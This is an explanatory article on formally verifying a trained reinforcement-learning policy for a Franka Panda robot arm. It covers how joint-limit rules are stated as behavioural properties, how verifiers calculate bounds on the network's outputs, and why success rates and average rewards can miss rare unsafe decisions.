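# Formally verifying what a trained reinforcement-learning policy decides on a robot arm

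## A robot-arm policy as a function that can be checked

Formal verification of a reinforcement-learning policy means proving, by calculation, what a trained neural network will output for every input in a stated range. Computer scientists first developed formal verification for circuits and software, where one overlooked case can cause a failure. On a robot arm, it can determine, for example, whether any input in that range makes the network command a joint to turn past its limit. Testing may find such an input but cannot show that none exists.

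The Panda, a research arm from Franka Emika, is a simple example. It has seven joints, and the first, at the base, turns between −166 and 166 degrees, according to Franka Emika's *Panda Datasheet* (2019). Suppose this joint is already as far left as it can go, and a trained network has to output the next rotation. The target for the hand may be anywhere within reach, and the other joints may be at any angle. Anyone can run the network to see what rotation it outputs for one target and one posture, but it is harder to know what it outputs for all of them.

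On the real arm, a further turn to the left would probably do little damage. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* requires every commanded joint angle to lie between the joint's minimum and maximum, and the controller immediately aborts the motion if an angle is outside that range. The case is useful because the right answer is obvious to a person but cannot be determined by inspecting the network.

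### Reinforcement learning and the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program receives an observation, which for an arm might be its joint angles and the target's position. It outputs an action, such as a small rotation, and receives a reward, a number that the designers' formula computes from what just happened. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as reaching for a target until the hand arrives or the allotted steps run out. Training adjusts the program to increase the expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for more the earlier it comes.

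The designers don't list the correct action for each situation. They write the reward formula, and training finds actions that score well under it. This saves them a lot of work but also means nobody wrote down what the arm will do at its joint limit.

Training produces a policy, the rule that maps each observation to an action. In deep reinforcement learning this rule is a neural network, a function built in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers *a* from the layer before, computes *Wa + b* with a table of weights *W* and a list of offsets *b*, and applies a simple function to each result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Corsi's doctoral thesis at the University of Verona, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes a worked example of a small network in which one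 unit has the weights 2 and −1. Given the inputs 2 and 1, this unit computes 2·2 − 1 = 3 and passes on 3, but given 1 and 5, it computes −3 and passes on 0.

The network's weights stay fixed after training, so a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action chooses the same action whenever it receives the same observation. Every weight is recorded, and the arithmetic is only multiplication, addition and comparison with zero, although people often call such networks black boxes. There is no short description of what thousands of these operations do together.

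### The Panda network

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) checked a Panda arm policy small enough to describe in full. Its task is to rotate the joints in small steps until the arm reaches a target.

| Part of the network | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs *x*₀ to *x*₅ | 6 | joint angles, scaled so that 0 is the right-hand limit and 1 the left-hand limit |
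| Inputs *x*₆ to *x*₈ | 3 | coordinates of the target, scaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Outputs *y*₀ to *y*₁₁ | 12 | one score for each rotation, two directions per joint |

The network covers six of the arm's seven joints. The omitted joint is presumably the last, which turns the hand about its own axis and so does not change the hand's position.

The highest of the twelve outputs determines which joint the arm turns and in which direction. Each step turns that joint by 2 degrees and takes about a hundredth of a second. On the first joint, which has a range of 332 degrees, a step changes the scaled input by roughly 0.006. No output corresponds to standing still, so some joint has to move at every step. When only the first joint is at its left limit, eleven of the twelve rotations stay within the joint limits.

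The scores come from Rainbow, a value-based training algorithm, so each one estimates the total future reward that would follow from taking the corresponding action now. Only the order of the scores affects the arm's behaviour. Moving one joint at a time is a crude way to steer an arm, but it helps verification because each score corresponds to exactly one movement, so a rule about movements becomes a rule about which score is largest.

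Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, studied a network with the same inputs and outputs and reported that it had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units each. A plain network of that shape has 5,580 weights and offsets, which is tiny by current standards. Marchesini, Corsi and colleagues (2019), in *Double Deep Q-Network for Trajectory Generation of a Commercial 7DOF Redundant Manipulator*, trained a forerunner of this policy for a commercial seven-joint arm and transferred it to the real robot without further training.

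### Average reward and success rate

To judge a policy like this, engineers usually run the finished policy for *N* test episodes and compute its average reward and success rate. The average reward is the sum of the rewards in each episode, averaged over the *N* episodes. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the policy completed the task. If the hand reaches the target in 47 of 50 episodes, the success rate is 94 percent.

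For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Robotic Arm's Target Reaching Performance Enhancement* (2025) reports a success rate of 100 percent and an average reward of −1.8 for a simulated Panda arm after 100,000 training steps. The success rate is easy to interpret, but the average reward means little without the reward formula, and readers can compare it only with results from policies tested under the same formula.

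Both scores summarise episodes that took place. If no test episode brought the first joint to its left limit, neither score reflects what the network outputs there.

### The verification question

Formal verification starts from the network as a function *f*, which turns a list of nine numbers *x* into a list of twelve numbers *f*(*x*). The person doing the checking specifies a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. The question is then whether

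*x* ∈ *X* ⇒ *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*,

or in words, whether every input in *X* produces an output in *Y*. The set *X* is usually a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input, although many methods also accept other shapes with flat sides. For the arm at its left limit, *X* fixes the first input at 1 and lets the other eight range from 0 to 1. *Y* contains every list of twelve scores in which "turn the first joint left" is not the highest, leaving aside some care that the exact wording needs. Some authors set the problem up the other way round. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let *Y* stand for the unsafe outputs, so that a single input leading into *Y* counts as a failure.

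The question concerns one decision at a time, not what the arm does next. Marzari and colleagues describe checks of this sort as the most mature class of tools for reinforcement learning. The question also doesn't depend on how likely an input is, so a box may well include postures that the arm never takes up, or could not take up without hitting itself.

Evaluating the network on a grid of postures and targets would take too long and would not answer the question for targets between the grid points. With the first joint at its limit and the next five on a grid of 2-degree steps, the datasheet's ranges give about 27 billion postures. A grid of targets one centimetre apart, filling a sphere whose radius is the arm's reach of 855 millimetres, multiplies that number by 2.6 million. A computer that evaluated the network a billion times a second would need more than two years to get through the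 combinations.

Random sampling takes far less computation, but it can miss rare violations. Suppose the network outputs the forbidden rotation on one ten-millionth of the box. A million random test inputs would miss every such case about nine times out of ten. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, the search for an input that breaks the rule. One such input, called a counterexample, proves that the network violates the rule, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network obeys it, however long the search.

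Verification avoids the problem by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if the first input to the earlier unit with weights 2 and −1 lies between 0 and 2, and the second lies between 1 and 5, the weighted sum must lie between −5 and 3, and the ReLU output between 0 and 3. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs. Repeating it through all the layers gives lower and upper limits on the twelve scores that hold everywhere in the box, though these limits are often much wider than the scores' true range.

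### Proved, violated, undecided

Because of that slack, a verifier working with ranges can return one of three verdicts on a box: proved if the property holds at every input in the box, violated if it fails at every input, and undecided if the computed limits establish neither.

Suppose, for example, that on some box the score for turning the first joint left lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the score for turning it right lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Left can never have the highest score, so the property is proved there. If the score for left lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and no other score exceeds 0.7, the arm turns left on the whole box and the property is violated. If left lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and right between 0.5 and 0.9, with all other scores lower, the ranges overlap and the box stays undecided, because left may have the highest score at some inputs or at none. The usual remedy is to split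 the box into smaller ones and calculate the ranges again.

A violated box is a stronger finding than a violated property, because the property must fail at every point in the box, while a single counterexample anywhere in *X* makes the property false. Research papers often label such results SAT and UNSAT, but the meanings of these labels vary. In the 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues, SAT means that the property holds, while in the chapter of Corsi's thesis that introduces the verification problem, it means that the solver has found a violation.

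A verifier is sound if it never calls a property proved when the property is false, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Neither alone makes a verifier useful, since a program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound and one that answers "proved" to everything is complete.

A safety claim needs a sound method, even if the method is not complete. In the work on the Panda, the 2020 study by Corsi and colleagues estimates the range of each output from a sample of inputs. Sampling makes the method fast but not sound, because the true range may be wider than the estimate, so they call it semi-formal. ProVe, the verifier in the 2021 paper, calculates guaranteed ranges. Corsi describes it as sound but, in its basic form, not complete, because it stops dividing the boxes once they reach a preset minimum size, and some may still be undecided.

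Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks. They can exploit the fact that each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. However, the Panda network's 128 hidden units allow 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, about 3 × 10³⁸. Most of them never occur, and good solvers rule out many more at once. But the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. A complete verifier may therefore take too long to be practical, even for a network this small.

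### From aircraft to robots

Early work on this approach focused on aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a sound and complete verifier that Corsi's thesis calls a breakthrough. Researchers tested it and its successors on networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which use five measurements of distance, heading and speed to choose one of five manoeuvres. An arm policy that picks one of twelve rotations has much the same form, and from 2020 the Verona group applied the method to arms and mobile robots. Progress on physical machines was slower. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues still found little work that applied modern verifiers to real systems controlled by reinforcement learning.

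## What average reward and success rate leave out

Engineers already test the robot policies they train, so the case for adding a verifier depends on what the usual scores miss. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues argued that total reward and success counts are not informative enough about safety. Combined with later work, their argument has four premises: both scores average over episodes, both count only states that the policy visited, both merge many decisions into one number, and deployment can bring states that the tests did not. All four are true, but how much follows from them is less clear, because a good tester has an answer to each.

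### Averages over episodes

Suppose one policy scores 95 in every episode. Another scores 100 in 99.9 percent of episodes and −4,900 in the rest, perhaps because the arm hits expensive equipment. The second policy's mean is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 4,900 = 99.9 − 4.9 = 95, so average reward does not distinguish the two.

A real test would probably mislead the engineers further. The erratic policy has about a 61 percent chance of completing 500 episodes without a disaster. Its measured average would then be 100, so it would look better than the steady one. A single disaster in 500 episodes would bring the average down to 90.

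If a reward of −4,900 accurately reflects how bad the crash is, the two policies are equally good by the designers' own standard. Designers who disagree should, in principle, raise the penalty, but a larger penalty makes the mean harder to measure, because the mean then depends more on events that a test is unlikely to include. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A policy that crashes more than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected reward, and the company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that its policy is better than that.

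Success rate has no penalty to adjust, so an arm that stops a centimetre short of its target and an arm that strikes the table both count as one failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, point out that a policy that always completes 90 percent of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Success rate can also be too high. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 test scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 percent.

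### States the policy did not visit

A network's output can do no harm in a state that never occurs, and Corsi and colleagues note that the inputs in a box are not equally likely to occur. If the test episodes start from the same mix of situations that the arm will meet at work, they pass through a fair sample of the states that matter. On this view, most of the states that the tests missed are not a concern.

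However, a fair sample can still be too small. Suppose a policy completes *n* independent episodes without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 episodes the bound is about 0.6 percent. An arm that reaches for a thousand targets a day could have that clean record and still fail six times a day.

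The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero. But showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a failure. At five seconds each, that is almost six months of running one arm continuously. The episodes also have to be independent. Each state within an episode depends on the one before, so a tester cannot lower the bound by counting every step as a separate trial.

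### The Jumping World experiment

A policy can have a clean test record and still make decisions that break an obvious rule. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shows this with policies trained for Jumping World, a small game in which an agent moves from cell to cell on a grid towards a target. The obstacles are placed at random in each episode. The network has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and takes eight numbers as input: the agent's two position coordinates, four sensor readings that show whether there is an obstacle in each direction, and the target's two coordinates. Its four outputs correspond to left, right, up and down. Random noise shifts each of the agent's position coordinates by up to half a cell, which makes the set of possible inputs continuous.

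The agent must not move in a direction where a sensor reports an obstacle. Every move has a predictable result, so a policy that obeys this rule on all inputs cannot collide.

Corsi, Amir and their co-workers trained with five random seeds, which set the network's initial weights, and kept five snapshots from each run, for a total of 25 policies. Each policy ran for 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 actions, and none collided. The team then ran ProVe, the verifier from the 2021 work on the Panda, and found violating inputs for every seed. They then started the agents near those inputs and counted collisions again.

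| Seed | Success rate | Collisions in ordinary tests | Share of inputs violating the rule | Collisions when started near those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 91% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0% | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 94% | 0% | 0.06% | 1.1% |

The published table gives no units, but the study defines the share of violating inputs as a percentage of the input domain. Its corresponding figures for a navigation task go up to 6.5, so they cannot be fractions. The 0.09 for seed 0 therefore means 0.09 percent, not 9 percent.

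The text says that the team selected only policies with at least 95 percent success, but the table lists rates of 91 to 95 percent. In the unsuccessful episodes, the agents got stuck in endless loops. The discrepancy doesn't affect the collision figures, but it weakens the claim that insufficient training cannot explain the violations.

The result does not mean that these policies are dangerous in normal use. The collision rates of 1 to 2 percent apply to starting points that a verifier helped to choose, and ordinary episodes seem to come near such points very rarely. If even a tenth of the 120,000 actions had fallen in the region the rule covers, and had sampled it evenly, each policy would have collided about 6 to 11 times. The tester's objection about unvisited states therefore still largely holds here. But the experiment shows that 500 clean episodes do not guarantee that a network will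 always avoid an obstacle its sensors report.

Corsi and colleagues (2024) also checked whether the chosen starting points were difficult for any policy, and found that they were hard only for the network whose errors had picked them out. The check used their second task, in which a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives 15 distance readings and the target's direction and distance. Five policies collided in 1 to 2 percent of ordinary runs, but in 17 to 23 percent of runs that began near their own violating inputs. When four of them started near the violating inputs of the fifth, they collided in only 1 to 3 percent of runs. Policies trained with a different algorithm, TD3, also collided more often near their own violating inputs, in 12 to 34 percent of runs compared with 1 to 2 percent of ordinary runs.

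The usual scores did not reflect these differences. In Jumping World, violations were concentrated in different parts of the grid for different seeds. They also moved late in a single training run, when the snapshots all performed about equally well. Among policies that passed the same performance threshold, the average share of violating inputs rose with network size. Between networks with two layers of 32 units and those with six layers of 256, it rose from 0.09 to 0.20 percent in Jumping World and from 1.7 to 4.6 percent for the wheeled robot.

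### Many decisions in one number

An episode of Jumping World contains hundreds of decisions but counts only once in the success rate. With robot arms, an episode may count as a success even though something went wrong on the way. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies that follow written instructions and control a simulated Panda arm on 97 tasks. In one task, the arm has to put a coffee can on a plate, but the can is supporting a bottle. If the arm simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary checker still records a success because the can reaches the plate.

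With plain instructions, the policies completed 33.7 percent of the runs, and about 71 percent of those completed runs broke the safety condition. Luo and colleagues built every task around a hazard, with at least one direct but unsafe way to finish, so the 71 percent figure is a poor guide to how often policies finish unsafely in ordinary work. The policies were also large pretrained models that work from camera images, very different from the small Panda network.

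The evidence is mixed on whether policies that succeed more often are also safer. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) audited seven policies in simulation and divided the number of safety violations by the number of occasions on which a violation was possible. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, the more successful policies were much safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. On RoboCasa365, a set of more complex kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, though with only five policies this could easily be chance. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones. Success rate therefore gives some information about safety, but how much depends on the tasks, and finding out requires measuring safety as well.

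Both teams counted violations during test runs, which requires no formal proof. Engineers could do the same for the Panda by logging every step at which the network commands a joint past its limit. This would be better than relying on the success rate alone. In the 2020 study by Corsi and colleagues, the arm's success rate stayed high late in training while the share of covered inputs on which the joint-limit rules held dropped.

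But a count of violations depends on which situations the policy reaches. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a policy called GR00T had the lowest violation rate, 39 percent, on tasks where the danger lies in how the arm leaves the objects. It also completed only about 11 percent of all runs, so the low violation rate may partly reflect how rarely it got as far as putting anything down. Similarly, a policy that never brings its first joint to the limit would have no logged violations there, whatever its network would output at that limit.

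### Conditions after deployment

Small changes to a scene can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura et al., 2024) tested a real arm with a policy that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. During training, there was nothing else on the table. The policy succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts when there were other objects on the table but none were red, and in 4 of 50 when a second red object was in view.

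The sensible response is to test the policy in the new conditions, as Vincent and colleagues did. This works well if someone knows what will change. Vincent and colleagues had guessed that a second red object would cause trouble, but the results of their simulated tasks were harder to predict. A policy that picked up a can did much worse when they changed the colours of the can and the floor, while one that lifted a cube still did well when the cube was a new colour.

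Verification helps with some of these changes. A property that covers every value of the Panda policy's nine inputs also covers targets that no one thought to test. It does not cover anything that the inputs leave out, such as a person in the arm's path, a worn joint or a target sensor that gives false readings. Testing on a real arm is better than verification for checking those conditions.

### Better testing as an alternative

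Many of these complaints are about poor testing, which could be much improved. Snyder and colleagues report that manipulation tests usually have 10 to 60 trials and that researchers often do not say whether their comparisons are statistically valid. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on robot manipulation, uses three trials per task in simulation and three on a real robot. Even three successes in three trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 percent at 95 percent confidence.

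The simplest remedy is to report an interval with every success rate. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) does this for a gear-assembly task. Its policy succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, or 83.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 66.4 to 92.7 percent. Narrower intervals require more trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), estimating a single rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a policy with 60 percent success from one with 70 percent takes roughly 356 trials of each.

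The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that violates this by continuing through sunset, so the light changes between runs. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects instead of trials, since a hundred attempts with one new cup provide little evidence about cups in general.

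Sequential tests reduce the number of trials needed by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for comparing two policies on success or failure, and Snyder and colleagues extended the idea to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their method starts with the number 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by 1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better on average, the number does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new policy better. On existing data, the method needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance. *AnyRank* (2026)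 applies sequential testing to ranking several policies at once.

These methods make claims about averages much more reliable, but they still compare averages. Even if both means were known exactly, the methods would rate the steady policy and the erratic one from the earlier example as equal.

Reporting the whole distribution of rewards avoids that problem. Vincent and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the share of episodes that fall below any given reward. A simple version of this bound is the share observed in *n* test episodes plus √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)), where 1 − α is the confidence level. After 50 episodes, at 95 percent confidence, the added term is 0.17, so up to 17 percent of future episodes could score lower than the worst test run. Vincent and colleagues use a somewhat tighter formula, but 50 episodes are still far too few to measure the risk of the disasters in the example, which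 happen once in a thousand episodes.

Another option is to set separate limits for different kinds of failure, so that a high success rate cannot make up for a collision. To pass a policy, *ROBOGATE* (2026) requires a grasp success rate of at least 92 percent, no collisions, drops in no more than 3 percent of trials, and compliance with two further limits. It also concentrates its test runs on conditions where success and failure are about equally likely. The no-collision requirement still covers only the trials that were run.

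Searching for rare failures is more efficient than testing at random. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. They trained a second network to predict from the starting posture how likely the humanoid was to fall, using data from earlier versions that fell more often. By testing the postures with the highest predicted risk, they typically found a fall within about 33 episodes.

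The same predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate how often the humanoid falls. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which meant drawing risky postures more often than they normally occur and giving each resulting fall a correspondingly smaller weight. This took 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method also helped them choose between policies. Random testing could not rank 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid they compared, because those 36 never fell.

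Such a search depends on the final policy failing in much the same way as its weaker predecessors. If training has introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor may assign it a low risk, and a failure rate estimated from a limited number of episodes will often be too low. Like verification, targeted testing also needs a definition of failure. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that testing methods rely on an oracle, a way to tell whether the policy's behaviour in a given case is correct.

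These methods are enough for many purposes. If occasional failures are tolerable and the goal is to find out how often they happen, careful testing on the real arm measures this more directly than a proof about the network. Testing also covers the motors, sensors and sequence of movements, and some statistical methods check whole trajectories against a rule.

Testing a finite number of inputs cannot show that a failure is impossible, because the network could still choose the forbidden rotation at an input between the tested ones. A tester could rule this out with a guaranteed limit on how fast the scores change between inputs, but calculating that limit from the network's weights is itself a form of verification.

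## Behavioural properties: stating the joint-limit rule exactly

A verifier can check a rule only if it is stated exactly. "Never turn a joint past its limit" doesn't specify which inputs count as being at the limit or how the network's twelve scores must compare there. A behavioural property specifies both with an input region and an output condition, which are the sets *X* and *Y* of the verification question.

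In their 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues favour simple rules that forbid obvious mistakes, such as turning towards a nearby obstacle. They argue that more precise requirements take deep knowledge of the environment to write, and that forcing a policy to meet them may make it worse at its task. But a simple rule has to hold in almost any situation the robot could be in, so its input region is very large.

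### Intervals and orderings

The older kind of output condition keeps a single output within an interval:

if *x*₀ ∈ [*a*₀, *b*₀], …, *x*ₙ ∈ [*a*ₙ, *b*ₙ], then *y*ⱼ ∈ [*c*, *d*].

An interval property suits networks whose outputs are commands. If a network directly outputs the speed of the first joint, with positive numbers meaning left, the joint-limit rule is an interval property. When the joint is at its left limit, the output must lie between −*v* and 0, where *v* is the top speed.

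For the Panda policy, the joint-limit rule has to be an ordering property, built from comparisons such as *y*ᵢ < *y*ⱼ, rather than an interval for each score. Adding 10 to all twelve scores would not change any of the arm's movements, but it could push the scores outside their intervals.

In 2020 Corsi and colleagues wrote that earlier formal methods could not be applied directly to networks that choose the highest-scoring action, but rules that compare action scores already existed. The appendix of *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists fifteen properties for the aircraft system ACAS Xu, and most of them compare scores. One requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that the lowest score marks the best manoeuvre in these networks, so the rule requires that neither strong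 turn has the lowest score. Applying such a formula to an arm policy that chooses the highest score means reversing the inequality.

Extending the network can also turn an ordering into an interval. Since max(*a*, *b*) = *a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*), a few extra layers can compute the difference between one score and the highest of the others, and the rule holds exactly when this difference is negative. According to the 2021 paper, simple decision rules can be adapted in this way, but someone has to modify the network by hand and the verifier then has more work to do.

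### Never choose and always choose

The general formula in the 2020 and 2021 papers compares only two outputs. That is enough for a robot with two actions, because if "right" scores below "left", the robot turns left. With twelve actions, one comparison rarely determines which action the robot takes, and "the joint-limit rule" could mean any of several different rules.

| Rule for "turn the first joint left" (*y*₀) | Condition on the scores |
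|---|---|
| Never choose it | *y*₀ < max(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁) |
| Always choose it | *y*₀ > max(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁) |
| Always rank it last | *y*₀ < min(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁) |

A "never choose" rule is weak because it only requires some other rotation to score higher at each input, and that rotation can differ between inputs. For example, turning right may score higher than turning left when the target is on the right, while lowering the arm may score higher than turning left when the target is low. An "always choose" rule is much stronger, since it fixes the policy's decision throughout the region. A box gets the verdict "violated" when the rule fails at every input in it. For a "never choose" rule, apart from ties, this happens exactly when the network always chooses the forbidden action in that box.

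The Verona group used both kinds for its wheeled robot, which can turn left, turn right or go straight. One rule from 2020 required the robot to turn right when an obstacle was too close on the left and another was in front. The corresponding rule from 2021 only forbade it to turn left when an obstacle was close on the left. The second rule applies in more situations and takes less judgement to write, because the writer does not need to know the best action.

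### The joint-limit rule

The joint-limit rule for the Panda is a never-choose rule. For the first joint at its left limit it reads:

if *x*₀ = 1 and *x*₁, …, *x*₈ ∈ [0, 1], then *y*₀ < max(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁).

At the right limit, *x*₀ = 0 and *y*₁ is the score of the forbidden rotation, so the condition becomes *y*₁ < max(*y*₀, *y*₂, …, *y*₁₁). Each of the six joints has two such rules, twelve in total. If the outputs are numbered in pairs, *y*₂ᵢ must not be the highest score when joint *i* is at its left limit, and *y*₂ᵢ₊₁ must not be the highest when it is at its right limit.

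When several joints are at their limits, their rules apply together. If the first two joints are at their left limits, the first joint's rule allows *y*₂, the score for turning the second joint left, to be the highest, but the second joint's rule forbids it. A policy that obeys all twelve rules therefore always picks a rotation that stays within the limits, at least when each joint is either exactly at a limit or more than a step away from it.

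### Below one score or below all of them

The 2020 paper by Corsi and colleagues writes the output condition as *y*₀ < [*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁]. Taken literally, the formula puts *y*₀ below every other score, which is the "always rank it last" rule. But the explanation under the formula requires *y*₀ to be lower than "at least one of the others", which is the never-choose rule. The 2021 paper and Corsi's thesis repeat the explanation.

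Suppose that at some input turning left scores 0.4, turning right scores 0.9 and the other ten rotations score between 0.1 and 0.8. The arm turns right, as it should, so the never-choose rule holds. The literal formula fails because at least one harmless rotation scores lower than turning left.

Two further inferences from the definitions support the weaker reading. When the first two joints are both at their left limits, the literal formula would require *y*₀ < *y*₂ for one joint and *y*₂ < *y*₀ for the other, which is impossible. The 2020 formula avoids this contradiction by keeping the other inputs strictly between 0 and 1. But a network's scores change continuously, so the two scores would still have to become exactly equal where the two limits meet, a condition a trained network would almost never satisfy.

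The weaker reading also fits the high safe rates that Corsi and colleagues found early in training. Suppose an untrained network ranks the twelve rotations in the same order everywhere. Under the never-choose reading, it breaks only the rule for its top-ranked rotation, throughout that rule's region, so its average safe rate is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Under the literal reading, it obeys only the rule for its lowest-ranked rotation, so its average safe rate is about 8 percent.

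*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* contains a similar slip. Marzari and colleagues define the output set as the unsafe outputs. But in their example of a robot that must not drive forward into an obstacle, they set it to max(*y*₁, *y*₂) > *y*₀, where *y*₀ is "forward", which is the safe condition. A verifier that used both definitions as written would report a violation whenever the robot behaved correctly.

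### At the limit or close to it

The sources also describe the input region in two ways. In the 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues first state the rule for a joint that is "close to the left limit", then define the property for a joint whose angle equals the limit. The thesis contains the same two versions.

If *x*₀ has to equal 1, the region is one face of the nine-dimensional box of possible inputs. It has no thickness in the *x*₀ direction, so a share of its volume is measured over the eight inputs that can still vary. If *x*₀ only has to be close to 1, say between 1 − *δ* and 1, the region is a band that includes the face. A proof for the band therefore covers the face, but not vice versa.

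An arm can pass its limit without ever being exactly at it. A first joint that starts at the centre and turns left in steps of 2 degrees reaches its limit of 166 degrees after 83 steps. If it starts one degree further left, it reaches 165 degrees after 82 steps, where *x*₀ is about 0.997. The next left turn would take it to 167 degrees without the rule for *x*₀ = 1 ever applying.

If the band is too wide, however, a rule that the policy must never choose a left turn inside it would count good decisions as violations. Ten degrees from the limit, for example, a left turn is still allowed and may be the best way to reach the target. The right width depends on how far the arm can travel between decisions.

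### Ties, sampling and impossible inputs

If "turn left" ties with another action for the highest score, the choice depends on the software. Many libraries return the first of several equal maxima, so they would always select *y*₀, the output for turning the first joint left. The strict inequality *y*₀ < max(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁) is the cautious option because it counts such a tie as a violation.

Published properties are less consistent. In its list of aircraft properties, *SpecRepair* (2021) writes one as *y*₁ ≤ max(…), so that a tie passes, and the next as *y*₁ > min(…), so that a tie fails. Tied outputs usually make up a negligible share of a region, but a proof has to count them as either passing or failing. The strict rule also fits the usual mathematical set-up. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the acceptable outputs form either a polytope (a flat-sided shape that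 includes its surface) or everything outside one. The scores for which "turn left" wins or ties satisfy eleven inequalities of the form *y*₀ ≥ *y*ⱼ, so they form a polytope, and the acceptable outputs are everything outside it.

Policies that choose at random pose a more serious difficulty. Many training algorithms produce a policy that outputs a probability for each action and then samples one. Suppose the forbidden rotation has probability 0.08 and the most likely rotation 0.2. The never-choose rule holds because the forbidden rotation is not the most likely, but in ten decisions at the limit the arm has a 57 percent chance of turning the wrong way at least once. The Panda policy avoids this because it always takes the action with the highest score.

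A policy that samples its actions usually computes their probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action *i* the probability exp(*y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ). This is never exactly zero, so the rule has to set an upper limit on the forbidden action's probability. If some other score exceeds *y*₀ by at least *m*, that probability is at most 1/(1 + *e*^*m*). To keep it below one in a million, *m* has to be about 13.8. The rule is then an ordering property with a margin: *y*₀ + 13.8 < max(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁).

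The region contains targets that the arm cannot reach, as well as postures in which it would hit itself. If the target coordinates span a cube that just encloses the sphere of the arm's reach, the sphere fills 52 percent of the cube, so almost half of the targets are out of reach.

These extra inputs don't invalidate a proof, which then covers more inputs than it needs to. But they make a violation harder to interpret, because the network may fail only at impossible inputs. An engineer can check whether a single counterexample is physically possible by calculating where each link of the arm would be. Removing all the impossible postures from the region beforehand is much harder, because the region is a box with flat sides and the set of postures in which two links touch is curved.

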